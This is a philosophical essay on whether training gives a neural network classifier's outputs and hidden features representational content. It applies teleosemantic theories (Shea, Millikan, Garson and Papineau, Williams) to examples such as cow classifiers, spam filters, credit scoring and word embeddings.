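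The account fits output states fairly well. Shea assigns functions to the outputs of whole systems, and the "cow" state is the output of the whole classifier. Each training step strengthens the network's disposition to enter that state for photographs with the target "cow" and weakens it for the others. Training therefore stabilises agreement with the targets. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It counts an outcome as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour.

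A training step may not be feedback in the relevant sense, though. A rat gets food because it pressed a lever, but a classifier's answer doesn't bring anything about. The program compares the answer with a stored target and corrects the weights, most of all when the answer is wrong. But Shea's condition also includes learning from bad consequences, as when a rat that dislikes swimming learns to find a platform hidden under the water, and near misses that make success more likely next time. Training by correction resembles these cases more than it resembles feeding a rat. Shea doesn't define learning with feedback exactly, but points to the behavioural sciences' use of the term, which leaves supervised training near the edge of the category.

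Shea also requires a function to be robust before it can help to explain content. The system must produce the output in response to a range of different inputs, and must succeed in a range of different circumstances. Small variations don't count as different inputs, so a device isn't robust just because it responds to 19.5°C as well as 20°C, as it probably will. The logistic unit with its single input isn't robust, so training doesn't give it a function of the kind Shea requires. A full-sized cow classifier probably is robust, since a white calf seen from the front and a black bull seen from behind in the rain produce very different patterns of pixels.

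A deeper worry is that people chose the training targets. Shea's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), held that the outputs of a supervised network get their content from the intentions of the person who builds it. Shea saw no need for any other account, and he thought rival theories tended to bring the builder's intentions back in, because the builder picks the training examples. If this is right, training only passes on a meaning that people supplied.

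The later book suggests a reply, although Shea doesn't apply it to classifiers. He says that to explain why the person in the experiment presses the F key, we need to mention the money but needn't say why money reinforces behaviour. Similarly, to explain why the network goes into its "cow" state when it does, we need to mention which targets corrected it but needn't say why anyone recorded them. If a faulty sorting machine had produced the same targets by accident, every step of training would have been the same, and training would have stabilised the same output. The builders' intentions helped cause this function, but they don't seem to be part of what it consists in.

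Shea thinks that appeals to representation explain most when evolution, learning and survival all favour the same outcome, as when an animal gets food. He contrasts such cases with a rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain, a behaviour that only learning stabilises. He still counts what the rat acquires as a real function that can support real content, but he calls such cases marginal and says that representation explains less in them. A classifier is in the same position as the rat, since learning is the only one of the three processes that applies to it.

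### Selection within a single network

Shea's account does not require selection among rivals. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, keep selection but follow Garson's generalized selected effects theory, on which something can be selected by persisting better than its rivals, even if it is never copied. If connections in a brain can be selected this way, connections in an artificial network might be too.

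Garson and Papineau illustrate the idea with a rat in a new place, where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and each connects to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat eats a red thing and gets food, then tries a blue thing and gets nothing, so its brain keeps the connection from the red neuron and loses the one from the blue neuron. The surviving connection now has the function of causing the rat to eat, because that effect is why it survived. They think something like this happens in real brains, where the chemical dopamine appears to strengthen the connections that were active just before an unexpected reward.

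A logistic unit with two inputs can learn the same lesson. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is again 0.1. A red example with target 1 raises the red weight to 0.05, and a blue example with target 0 lowers the blue weight to −0.05. The blue connection disappeared in the rat, but here it remains and has a useful effect of its own, keeping the output down when something blue appears. Gradient descent adjusts every connection and normally removes none. Garson and Papineau allow for groups of connections that become stronger than others without eliminating them, so their account may still apply. But "persisting better" is then a loose description of what happened to the red weight. The phrase would fit better if engineers pruned the network by deleting the connections that contribute least.

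Kingsbury objected that functions without copying would be far too common. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but being hard is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks don't form a population in the biological sense, because how fast one rock erodes makes no difference to the others. They add that the rocks don't undergo cumulative selection, in which the results of one round become the starting point for the next.

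Weights do better than rocks in both respects. Suppose two connections are active at once, and the first already has a weight of 2. The output is 0.88, so the error is 0.12, and one training step raises the second weight from 0 to about 0.012. Without the first connection, the step would have raised it to 0.05. How much a weight grows therefore depends on how much the other weights have already reduced the error. Training is also cumulative, because each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. This supplies what Goldstein and Levinstein's argument lacked. Unlike a marble, a weight belongs to a set of interacting parts, and training changes each part according to its effect on the set's output.

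Gradient descent also meets a condition that Garson and Papineau use to distinguish two kinds of learning. For a connection to gain a function through selection, its effects have to influence whether it lasts or grows, as they do in gradient descent. When a dog learns that a bell precedes food, by contrast, connections form between neurons that were active together, whatever effects the connections have. These connections can only have functions that derive from the learning mechanism.

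This kind of selection applies to connections more easily than to output states. The position for "cow" in the last layer exists before and after training, and no other state competes for its place. Training changes only when the state occurs. Garson and Papineau say that a part can have the function of doing something in response to a condition, as the pineal gland has the function of releasing melatonin when the light dims. One could therefore say that the connections have the function of producing the "cow" state in response to certain photographs. On this view, the state gets its function from the connections that produce it.

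### The training algorithm as a maker of classifiers

On Millikan's theory, a network's states can have derived functions even if no selection occurs inside the network. They would get these functions from the training algorithm, as the chameleon's pattern on the carpet gets its function from the pigment mechanism. Programmers copy the code for gradient descent from one project to the next because the networks it produced worked better than those produced by other methods. The code therefore belongs to a reproductively established family, and it seems to meet all the conditions for a direct proper function.

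The algorithm has a relational function, which is to produce a classifier that fits whatever data it receives. Given the company's 10,000 photographs and their targets, it is supposed to produce a network that goes into its "cow" state for the kind of photograph that has the target "cow". Which kind that is remains to be settled, because those photographs have more than one thing in common. The state derives its function of sorting photographs in this way from the algorithm's function, although no earlier network sorted them.

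This account has the advantage of clearly covering new photographs. A network can lower its loss by memorising the training examples, and if its function were only to lower that loss, a network that memorised them would perform its function perfectly. But people kept copying gradient descent because many of the networks it produced also got new examples right, so producing such networks is part of what the algorithm is for.

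Shea accepts that learned states can have derived functions but thinks that these are often too vague to settle much. Babies are born with a tendency to look at faces, and this probably evolved for keeping track of individual people. So when a baby learns a new face, the learned state has the fairly specific function of keeping track of that person. The mechanism by which a dog links a bell with food is more general. It can link almost any patterns that go together, so we can infer from its function only that a new link should track something useful. Gradient descent is at least as general, because the same code can train a network to recognise cows, tumours or bad debts.

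Shea's complaint has less force for output states than for states elsewhere in the network, which have no targets of their own. The company's data contain a target for every photograph, so an output state's derived function can be as specific as those targets. The dog's brain has no such record of what its new link ought to respond to.

Garson and Papineau remark that the disagreement over derived functions may not be worth pursuing, since both views usually assign the same functions. The views assign different functions in some cases in the brain, such as addiction, and a programming error can have the same effect in machine learning. Suppose somebody types a plus sign instead of the minus sign in the update rule. The first step on the hide photograph then takes the weight to −0.05 and the output to 0.488. Further steps push the output towards 0, although the target is 1. This training stabilises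 disagreement with the targets. On Shea's account, and probably on Garson and Papineau's, a larger network trained in this way would acquire the function of going into its "cow" state when there is no cow. If its function instead derives from the algorithm, the network is still supposed to recognise cows and fails every time.

Most engineers would surely say that the network was broken, which favours derived functions. But a product has a derived function only if it comes about in roughly the Normal way. A program with one wrong character is nearly identical to a working program yet does the opposite, so it is hard to say whether its product meets this condition.

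Derived functions also depend on a long history outside the network. The first classifier trained with a completely new algorithm could not get a function this way, because nobody would yet have copied the algorithm for its results. Like a can opener built on a new principle, it would have to get its function from its inventor's intentions. On Shea's account, however, the same classifier could acquire functions from its own training.

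### Hidden features

Patterns of activity in a network's hidden layers, the layers between its input and its output, often correlate with recognisable features of the input, such as an edge or an ear. The training data contains no targets for these patterns. Shea's thesis describes NETtalk, a network that learned in the 1980s to convert English spelling into sounds. Its training targets were individual sounds, but patterns in its hidden layer fell into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants.

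Training shapes a hidden feature through the layers after it, and changes the feature's weights only as far as those layers let them affect the output. Suppose a hidden unit comes before the logistic unit, so that the input x produces a hidden activity h = ax, and the output depends on vh instead of wx. The gradient for the hidden weight a is then (p − target) × v × x. If a starts at 0, x and the target are both 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, one step raises a by 0.1 when v is 2, lowers it by 0.1 when v is −2, and leaves it unchanged when v is 0.

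This makes Garson and Papineau's account a natural fit for hidden features. A feature that helps to lower the loss tends to grow stronger because of that effect, in competition with other features that could also lower it. The other accounts fit hidden features less well. Derived functions imply only that a hidden feature should help to produce correct outputs, which is as vague as Shea feared. His own stabilised functions belong to whole systems rather than to their parts.

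In his thesis, Shea starts from the outputs to work out what the network's hidden parts represent. He groups hidden patterns that lie close together, since later layers tend to treat them alike. A group represents the property that its correctly classified training samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other groups, and that is relevant to the output task. In NETtalk, one group represents vowels, because whether a letter stands for a vowel affects how it sounds. If a new sample falls into that group but isn't a vowel, the network has made an internal error, even if its final answer is right. This gives hidden features fairly definite contents, but those contents are only as independent of people as the contents of the outputs are.

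Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the internal states of language models can be about anything besides text. They set two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have a history of selection or learning that gave it the function of carrying that information. They add the second condition because information alone can't be wrong. In a later post about the paper, they say that even a network that receives images needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

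Their main example is fine-tuning, a further stage of training that developers use partly to make a language model's answers more accurate. Internal states that help the model to be accurate survive this stage because of the information they carry, and accuracy depends on how the world is. The example works only if the developers rewarded accuracy and not something that resembles it. The two philosophers suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially in a narrow domain such as a board game.

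Goldstein and Levinstein describe a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a view of the board. The researchers then trained small separate classifiers, called probes, to identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carries information about the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that, in models of this kind, internal states carrying such information also affect which moves the model predicts.

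These results concern what information the states carry and what they do now, so they support the first condition more directly than the second, which is about why training produced the states. The gradient formula connects the two conditions, since training could not have strengthened a feature for its usefulness if the feature never affected the output. But some features may have been present in the random starting weights, and others may be side effects of changes that helped in another way, as a heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to follow a feature through training and see whether it grew because it carried information about the board.

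*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general objection. It accepts that selection can be described without mentioning representation, but argues that selection can fix a state's content only if something downstream already uses the state in an organised way, so a theory based on selection can't explain how representation begins. The small network has a version of this problem. If a and v both start at 0, both gradients are 0 and neither weight ever changes, because later layers can't learn to use a feature that doesn't exist yet, and the feature can't form until they use it.

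Random starting weights solve this problem for networks. If a and v both start at 0.1, one training step raises each to about 0.105, so the feature and its use grow together. Some use must exist at the start, but it can be slight and accidental.

An output state has no later layer to use it in this way. During training, the loss function takes the output state as an input and scores it, but the loss function doesn't respond to cows or benefit when the answer is right. It usually plays no part after training.

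## Who uses a label, and does the use decide what it means?

In Millikan's theory, a sign needs a consumer as well as a function. The consumers of a beaver's tail slap, for example, are the other beavers, which dive when they hear it. Even if training gives a classifier's output state a function, the state still needs a consumer, which has to be outside the network because the output is the last step in the network's calculation.

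In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga describes certain salamanders in which one mechanism detects the smell of a snake and sends a signal to a second, which makes the animal forage less. Foraging less was worth the lost food only when a predator was near, so the signal means that a predator is near.

To determine what a classifier's label means, then, one has to find something that responds to the output state and work out what that thing's job is and what had to be true when it did the job successfully.

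### The loss calculation

During training, the loss calculation responds to every output. Its job, together with the weight update that follows, is to produce weights that make the outputs agree with the targets. It can do this job whether a particular output is right or wrong. Bees that follow a false dance find no nectar, but a training program can use a wrong answer to improve the network. We can therefore explain the program's past successes without mentioning whether any single output matched its photograph, so the loss calculation seems to give the output state no content.

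The absence of the loss calculation after training is a smaller problem. A beaver that slaps the water when no other beaver is in earshot still gives a danger signal, because of how beavers responded to slaps in the past. Likewise, if the loss calculation had given the output state a content, the state could have kept that content after training.

### A program that acts on the output

With a spam filter, there is a better candidate for the label's user. Suppose a mail company trains a network to sort messages into "spam" and "not spam", and a second program moves every message labeled "spam" to a junk folder. That program's job is to keep unwanted messages out of the inbox. Moving a message helped the recipient only when the recipient didn't want it, so the "spam" label means that the recipient doesn't want this message.

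This content can differ from the standard in the training data. Suppose the company's staff recorded the target "spam" for every mass mailing, and one user subscribes to a newsletter about sheep and reads every issue. When the filter puts the newsletter in the spam class, its output agrees with the staff's standard, but moving the message does the user no good, so the state is false when judged by its use.

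According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a producer and its consumer are cooperative devices that evolved together, so that each can do its job in the Normal way only if the other does. The filter and the program that moves the mail fit this description fairly well, although engineers, rather than evolution, matched them to each other. On their first day of use, neither has any past successes, so their functions have to derive from those of older mail programs or from the engineers' intentions.

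Like the honeybee's dance, the "spam" state seems to direct as well as describe. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, named such signs after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. Her simplest case is a hen's food call. The call directs the chicks to come and eat, because that is what it is supposed to make them do. It also describes food as being there, because coming does them good only if there is food. The call leads straight to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. Likewise, the "spam" state describes a message as unwanted and directs the second program to move it, with no reasoning in between.

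Other outputs may only describe. On Millikan's view, a purely descriptive sign is useful only once some practical reasoning combines it with a goal. Two banks could use the same classifier, with the same weights, to label loan applicants "high risk". At one bank, a program automatically refuses the loan, so the output both describes the applicant and directs the refusal. At the other, a loan officer reads the output alongside the bank's policy and sometimes lends anyway, so the output seems only to describe the applicant. Millikan borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can tell someone what to buy or record what they have bought. If the list doesn't match the bag, the bag is wrong in the first case and the list is wrong in the second.

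Artiga argues that, on Millikan's theory, no sign can be purely descriptive. As he reads it, every consumer has the function of producing some effect, and a sign directs whatever effect it is supposed to make its consumer produce. All signs would then be pushmi-pullyu, meaning that they both describe and direct, including the one the loan officer reads. Millikan has replied that he misunderstands her position. The dispute doesn't affect the spam filter example, since both sides accept that some signs describe and direct.

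A consumer can also make a content broader than the class name suggests. The vervet monkeys in Papineau's *Teleosemantics* respond differently to each alarm call: they run into trees for a leopard, look up for an eagle and look down for a snake. A classifier's consumer may be less selective. Suppose a farm connects the cow classifier to a gate that closes whenever the "cow" state occurs, which keeps large animals off the road. The gate also does this when a horse at dusk triggers the state. If the gate's past successes include horses, the presence of a large animal is enough to explain them all, and the "cow" state is correct when it occurs for the horse. But if the state is used to add one to a count of the herd, its occurrence for the horse is an error.

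### A person who reads the screen

Many classifiers only display their results. Suppose a farmer walks to the gate whenever the screen shows "cow" and brings the animal back. These walks were worthwhile when a cow was at the gate, so for this use the network's state means that a cow is there now. A picture editor who searches an archive with the same network needs only photographs that show cows, even if the cows have since died. If a lorry with a picture of a cow on it passes the camera, the state is false for the farmer but may be true for the editor.

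On this account, a reader's opinion about a label doesn't settle its content. That separates it from Petersen's similar-sounding view that a program's output is wrong only by a standard people bring to it. A new farmhand who thought "cow" on the screen meant it was milking time would be mistaken, because telling people when to milk isn't why looking at the screen has been worthwhile. The content depends on why people's responses to the label succeeded, and they may not know the reason.

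What a label means can also depend on whose success counts. An applicant who reads "high risk" in a refusal letter will probably take it to mean "unlikely to repay". But suppose the lender, which acts on the label, also does better by refusing people who would repay early and so pay little interest. If those refusals count among its successes, the label means something closer to "unprofitable", and it is correct when applied to some very reliable borrowers. A theory that bases content on the success of the consumer, here the lender, can thus give a label a meaning that the people it describes would not expect.

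### What word embeddings describe

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Fintan Mallory applies a consumer-based theory in detail to one method of producing word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words inside a language program. In an abstract for a talk at Umeå University, Mallory identifies the method as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict missing words from the surrounding text, then keeps some of the network's weights as embeddings.

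Mallory concludes that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "cow" describes the words that appear around "cow", not the animals. This conclusion makes sense on a consumer-based method, because the next part of the small network uses the embedding to make a prediction, which succeeds when the right words occur together.

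The mathematics points the same way. Jumbly Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, cites a finding by Levy and Goldberg that one version of Word2Vec implicitly works with a measure called pointwise mutual information. For a word w and a context c it is

log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ],

where P(w, c) is the probability of finding the two together. Suppose "milk" occurs near 1% of all words but near 8% of the uses of "cow". The ratio is 8, and its logarithm is about 2.1. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0. Nothing in the calculation refers to cows or milk, only to how often words occur.

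Mallory also argues that changing one embedding into another corresponds to a change in what the embeddings represent, just as rotating the bee dance systematically changes the place it represents. Grindrod gives the best-known example of such regularity, in which the step from "man" to "woman" has roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen".

The same method should give contents to a classifier's hidden features. The last layer uses them to choose a class, and during training its choices succeeded when they matched the targets. A feature that helped it match the target "cow" would describe the photograph as having something that goes with that target, and would direct the last layer towards that class. The output state, however, has no consumer inside the network, so applying the method to it requires looking at whatever uses the output outside the network.

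Embeddings also have outside consumers. Grindrod notes that many programs use them, including ones that translate. A translation succeeds only if it preserves what the words mean, and a word's meaning depends on more than the words around it. So even if embeddings describe only a word's contexts when the small network that Word2Vec trains uses them, they might describe more when a translation program does.

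### Does the theory take the use for granted?

Looking for a consumer assumes that something is already organised to use the state. Yiling Wu's *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (March 2026) raises this objection to using teleosemantics, the family of theories that includes Millikan's, to explain how representation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of why a state represents anything at all from the question of why it represents one thing and not another. Wu does not object to teleosemantics as an answer to the second question.

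Wu objects that organised use is part of what needs explaining, and calls relying on it a vicious presupposition. Wu distinguishes this from ordinary incompleteness, and doesn't object to a theory leaving something unexplained, as every theory does.

With a spam filter, it is easy to see where the use comes from. Suppose the mail company connects the program that moves messages to a network with random weights. The program moves wanted and unwanted messages alike, and the network state that triggers it isn't about anything. After training, most of the moves help, and the company keeps the network and the program connected for that reason. The program never had to understand the state. As Artiga points out, a consumer can be described in purely causal and functional terms, as something that takes in a state and has the function of producing some activity.

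This seems to answer the objection for the simple kind of content that Millikan attributes to a beaver's tail slap. Wu asks about a more demanding kind, which requires, among other things, that a mistake count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only in an observer's judgment. A filter that never registers its mistakes doesn't meet this requirement, but a tail slap probably doesn't either.

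### Functions from people's intentions

People decide what to build classifiers for and how to use them, so a label's function might come from their intentions instead of its history. Millikan already allows a maker's intention to give a new can opener its function. But a can opener's maker usually knows what each part is for, whereas nobody chose the job of a particular hidden unit. Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that engineers' intentions don't give functions to the components of opaque neural networks, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those components work. His argument is weaker for output states, since engineers do decide which position stands for which class.

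Iwan Williams replies to Hurshman in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*. (Etiological functions are functions that come from history.) The conference programme, ESPP (2026), lists the paper for 2 July 2026, at the meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Utrecht. Williams defines what he calls deployment functions in two steps:

1. A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
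2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions thus has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. The second step doesn't require anyone to know about the component. Williams's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea, and Williams argues that forming the plates was therefore a function of the minerals.

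If this is right, a hidden feature can have a function that its engineers have never thought of. Suppose one feature of the cow classifier responds to grass, and this helps the classifier find cows on a farm where fields are rarely empty. The feature then has the function of carrying information about grass. When the classifier is shown a photograph of an empty field, the feature correctly indicates grass, even if the network then wrongly reports a cow. But the feature may misrepresent green carpet as grass. Knowing whether the error lies in the feature or elsewhere in the network would help an engineer repair it.

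Deployment functions make error depend partly on the user. The user's purpose sets the standard, but the user doesn't decide whether a given output meets it. If a farmer uses the classifier to find cows and it labels a horse "cow", the label is wrong even if he is satisfied with it. However, the definition doesn't specify when people must have the purpose. It would need to exclude a farmer who sees the horse and then claims he was looking for large animals all along.

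Intentions also can't give a component a function unless the component makes some contribution to the system's task. Suppose a company sells a classifier for detecting lies from photographs of faces, and it does no better than chance. The system has the deployment function of detecting lies, because people use it for that. But no component contributes to detecting them, so it is hard to see how any state inside could have the function of carrying information about lies. Williams can still say that the system fails at its job. Someone wrongly classified as lying would also want to say that the system's "lying" state misrepresents an honest face, but it is less clear that Williams can say this.

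Williams's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who study the insides of networks. These researchers mostly want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use a network for, which may differ from what training stabilised. This is a good reason to use deployment functions in such work, but it doesn't show that functions from training are unreal. Williams grants that those functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation.

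### The class name as a word

The farmer who looks at the screen sees a class name, not the classifier's output state. The name is an English word that had a function before anyone built the classifier. Millikan holds that speakers keep using a word because of its effects on hearers, and that hearers keep responding in the expected way because they often benefit from doing so. A stabilizing function, in her terms, is an effect that keeps speakers using the word and hearers responding to it.

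Grindrod uses this idea to argue that the words a language model produces have meaning, whether or not the model has anything like thoughts. On his account, a word has meaning on a given occasion only if its stabilizing function is part of why it appears there. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand fails this test, because its path has nothing to do with how people use the words. Grindrod thinks that a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one also fails. A large language model passes, in his view, because training on a huge record of past use has made it sensitive to the reasons people use words where they do.

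*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that an expression's meaning on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's communicative intentions and that language models have none. Grindrod holds that a convention may have needed speakers' intentions to get started without needing them every time someone follows it.

A class name is an easier case. An engineer typed "cow" into the list because people who read English would understand it in the usual way. The word's function therefore helps to explain why it appears on the screen, although the network has learned nothing about words. The engineer also intended to communicate, and formed that intention once for all later occasions, like a road authority that installs a sign to display "ICE" in freezing weather. A single word isn't a full statement, but people have long put names beside pictures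 and on cages, and readers take such a name as a claim about what is there.

Either the output state or the class name can therefore be wrong while the other is right. If someone swaps the two names in the list, the output state for a cow at the gate is still right, but the farmer acts on the wrong name and stays at home.

### When the cow classifier finds pasture

Suppose the farm buys new cameras and a land surveyor takes over the old network. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood on pasture, and she has noticed that the "cow" state often occurs for empty fields as well. She runs the network on photographs taken from the road, and a program marks a place as pasture whenever the state occurs. She changes neither the weights nor the class names. Assume for the moment that training gave the state the function of picking out cows. The state occurs for 100 of her photographs:

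| What the photograph shows | Number | As a sign of cows | As a sign of pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow on pasture | 45 | correct | correct |
| Empty pasture | 45 | incorrect | correct |
| A cow somewhere else | 5 | correct | incorrect |
| Neither | 5 | incorrect | incorrect |

The state is right 50 times as a sign of cows and 90 times as a sign of pasture.

On Williams's definition, the network has the function of finding pasture as soon as the surveyor uses it for that. It also seems to keep the function of finding cows, because the definition counts design as well as use, and people designed the network to find cows. Williams doesn't rank the two functions, though his emphasis on current tasks favours finding pasture.

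On Millikan's theory the change is more gradual. At first the network is like a screwdriver that someone uses to open a tin of paint, and the surveyor's intention gives it a temporary function alongside the older one. If her maps turn out well and other surveyors copy the network for that reason, finding pasture becomes a direct proper function of the copies. The function of finding cows may eventually lapse, as flying did for the penguin's flippers. In the meantime the state can have both contents, since Millikan allows one sign to have different contents relative to different functions. The network's responses to the 45 photographs of empty pasture are then false alarms about cows but correct reports of pasture, so whether they count as errors depends on which function is meant.

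The training history still matters to the surveyor because it can help explain the network's errors. Suppose the network also misses many empty fields. Her purpose makes these misses errors, but they may occur because the training photographs included empty fields with the target "no cow", so training lowered the score for similar scenes.

The word on her screen is still "cow", which is false of an empty field. This doesn't bother the surveyor because she privately reads it as "pasture". Millikan distinguishes a public word's function from the function a speaker intends for it on one occasion, and notes that the two can conflict. If the surveyor sends her results to a colleague without explaining them, he will expect a cow in all 100 photographs and find one in only 50. Changing the name in the list to "pasture" would make the word true of 90 of the photographs.

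## Does training single out one property for a label to mean?

The comparison between the farmer and the surveyor assumed that training had given the "cow" state the function of picking out cows. But the photographs with the target "cow" had other things in common too. Suppose that 4,900 of the 5,000 photographs of cows show pasture, and so do 250 of the 5,000 photographs without cows. Suppose also that the annotators, the people who recorded the targets, made 100 mistakes. Three rules then fit the training data well:

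| What the "cow" state might mean | Targets the rule agrees with, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| There is a cow | 9,900 |
| The annotators called it a cow | 10,000 |
| There is pasture | 9,550 to 9,750 |

The pasture rule correctly sorts 4,900 photographs of cows and 4,750 of other scenes, which is 96.5% of the total. The annotators' 100 mistakes could raise or lower the rule's agreement with the targets by up to one percentage point, depending on which photographs they affect.

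On a proper-function theory, a label's content depends on which rule's fit explains why the network has the weights it has. The best-fitting rule therefore doesn't automatically give the content. The annotators' rule fits perfectly only because the targets are the annotators' verdicts.

### Cows or pasture?

Early in training, pasture explains the weights almost as well as cows do. Take a logistic unit with two inputs. One is 1 when the photograph contains a cow's shape, and the other is 1 when it contains grass. Both weights start at 0, so every output is 0.5. Leaving the annotators' mistakes aside, the average gradients are

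cow shape: (5,000 × −0.5) / 10,000 = −0.25

grass: (4,900 × −0.5 + 250 × 0.5) / 10,000 = −0.2325.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the shape weight by 0.025 and the grass weight by about 0.023. A real network doesn't start with a perfect detector of cow shapes, but grass is fairly easy to detect from its colour. If the shape input came on for only 4,500 of the cows, and also for 500 other scenes, its weight would rise by 0.02, less than the weight for grass. The network could learn the difference between cows and pasture from only 350 photographs, 100 of cows elsewhere and 250 of pasture without cows.

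Engineers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that correlates with the target in the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Koh, Hashimoto and colleagues studied it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020) by pasting pictures of birds onto new backgrounds. In their training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the land birds against land. A network trained in the standard way correctly classified about 97% of new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, but only about 60% of the waterbirds against land.

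In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the hidden layers of such networks and retrained only the last layer, on pictures with a balanced mix of backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of birds rose above 90%. The hidden layers had therefore learned plenty about birds, and much of the error came from how the last layer used that information.

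These experiments show what a network's output is sensitive to, but that doesn't establish what the output means. The grass weight grew because grass was correlated with the target "cow". If the company had photographed its cows in barns, the same procedure would have strengthened a response to straw. Pasture explains some of the weights, but only because responding to it helped the network match the targets.

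On a theory like Neander's, that may not be enough to exclude pasture. She excluded the light reflected by an apple as content because responding to the light is a means of responding to the apple. But grass is not part of the causal chain from a cow to a camera. A network that responded only to grass would not be responding to cows at all, so her theory seems to imply that its state means pasture.

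Millikan might try to exclude pasture by replying, as she did about the frog and the crow, that a signal can't mean something its producer receives no information about. Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that this reply excludes very little. Millikan used it for male hoverflies, which chase passing females but can't tell whether a female is fertile. Yet most females are fertile, so a signal that makes a female more likely makes a fertile female more likely too. Suppose that one passing object in 100 is a female, that nine females in ten are fertile, and that females trigger eight signals in ten. The signal then raises the probability of a fertile female from 0.9% to 72%. If carrying information just means raising a probability for some lawful reason, the signal carries information about fertility.

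Even a perfect cow classifier would also carry information about pasture, since 98% of the photographs that triggered the "cow" state would show pasture, compared with 51.5% of all the photographs. So information alone can't exclude pasture as the label's meaning, but a consumer such as the farmer can, because his walks to the gate succeeded when there was a cow.

### Cows or what the annotators called cows?

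Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss a fictional program called SmartCredit, which classifies a woman named Lucie as "high risk", so her bank refuses her a mortgage. To explain what makes the output mean that she is high risk, they adapt Saul Kripke's theory of names. According to Kripke, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because people once gave him the name and later speakers passed it on, and a speaker can use the name correctly while knowing almost nothing about him. Nobody gives SmartCredit a word in this way, but people coded its training cases "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring function rewarded agreement with the codes. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this anchors the output to the property of being high risk.

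This is a historical theory of content but not a proper-function theory. Cappelen and Dever do use functions later in the book to explain how SmartCredit attributes a property to a person. They still need to specify which property the training cases anchor, and they use two examples to show why this is difficult.

In one example, a programmer, Pat, goes through old bank records and applies the label "high risk" to people who defaulted. Pat also mistakenly applies it to A, B and C, who repaid their loans. It is then unclear whether the program, SmartCredit, is anchored to being high risk or to being either high risk or one of A, B and C. In the other example, Pat runs out of records and makes up some borrowers. There is no fact about whether an invented borrower is high risk, so perhaps SmartCredit is anchored to being someone Pat thinks would be high risk.

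Cappelen and Dever consider two rules. Under the first, the output means the property that all cases with the same code in fact share. Under the second, it means the property the coder intended the code to indicate.

The rule about shared properties works poorly on real data. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the targets were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs. They used a program to flag suspicious targets, and people then checked many of them. If training data contain mistakes at similar rates, hardly any class contains only things with the property it is named for. The rule would then give most classifiers a meaning that includes a list of particular mistakes.

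The rule about intentions gives the expected answer for Pat, but training then contributes very little to what the label means. A sign error in the update rule would not change Pat's intentions, yet Cappelen and Dever themselves think that inverting the updates should invert the contents.

A better way to choose is to look at what the network can learn from the mistakes in its training data. Suppose it gets 100 photographs of cows that it can't usefully tell apart, and one has the wrong target. The loss is lowest when the network gives each photograph a probability of 0.99 for "cow". That is still the higher probability, so the network goes into the "cow" state for all 100, including the photograph with the wrong target. Scattered mistakes therefore lower the network's confidence slightly without changing its answers, unless it memorises individual photographs.

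If all 100 wrong targets instead come from annotators mistaking horses at dusk for cows, the network can learn to go into the "cow" state for horses at dusk. Those mistakes then help explain its weights. The annotators' verdicts therefore explain the weights better than the presence of cows does, whereas the two explain them about equally well when the mistakes are scattered.

Even so, it would be odd if the state meant "the annotators would call this a cow", because the network would then be wrong whenever it disagreed with its annotators, even if they were mistaken. Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself after training and becomes better at finding cancer than the people who labelled its examples. If its output meant "those people would call this cancer", the detector would be wrong every time it corrected one of their errors.

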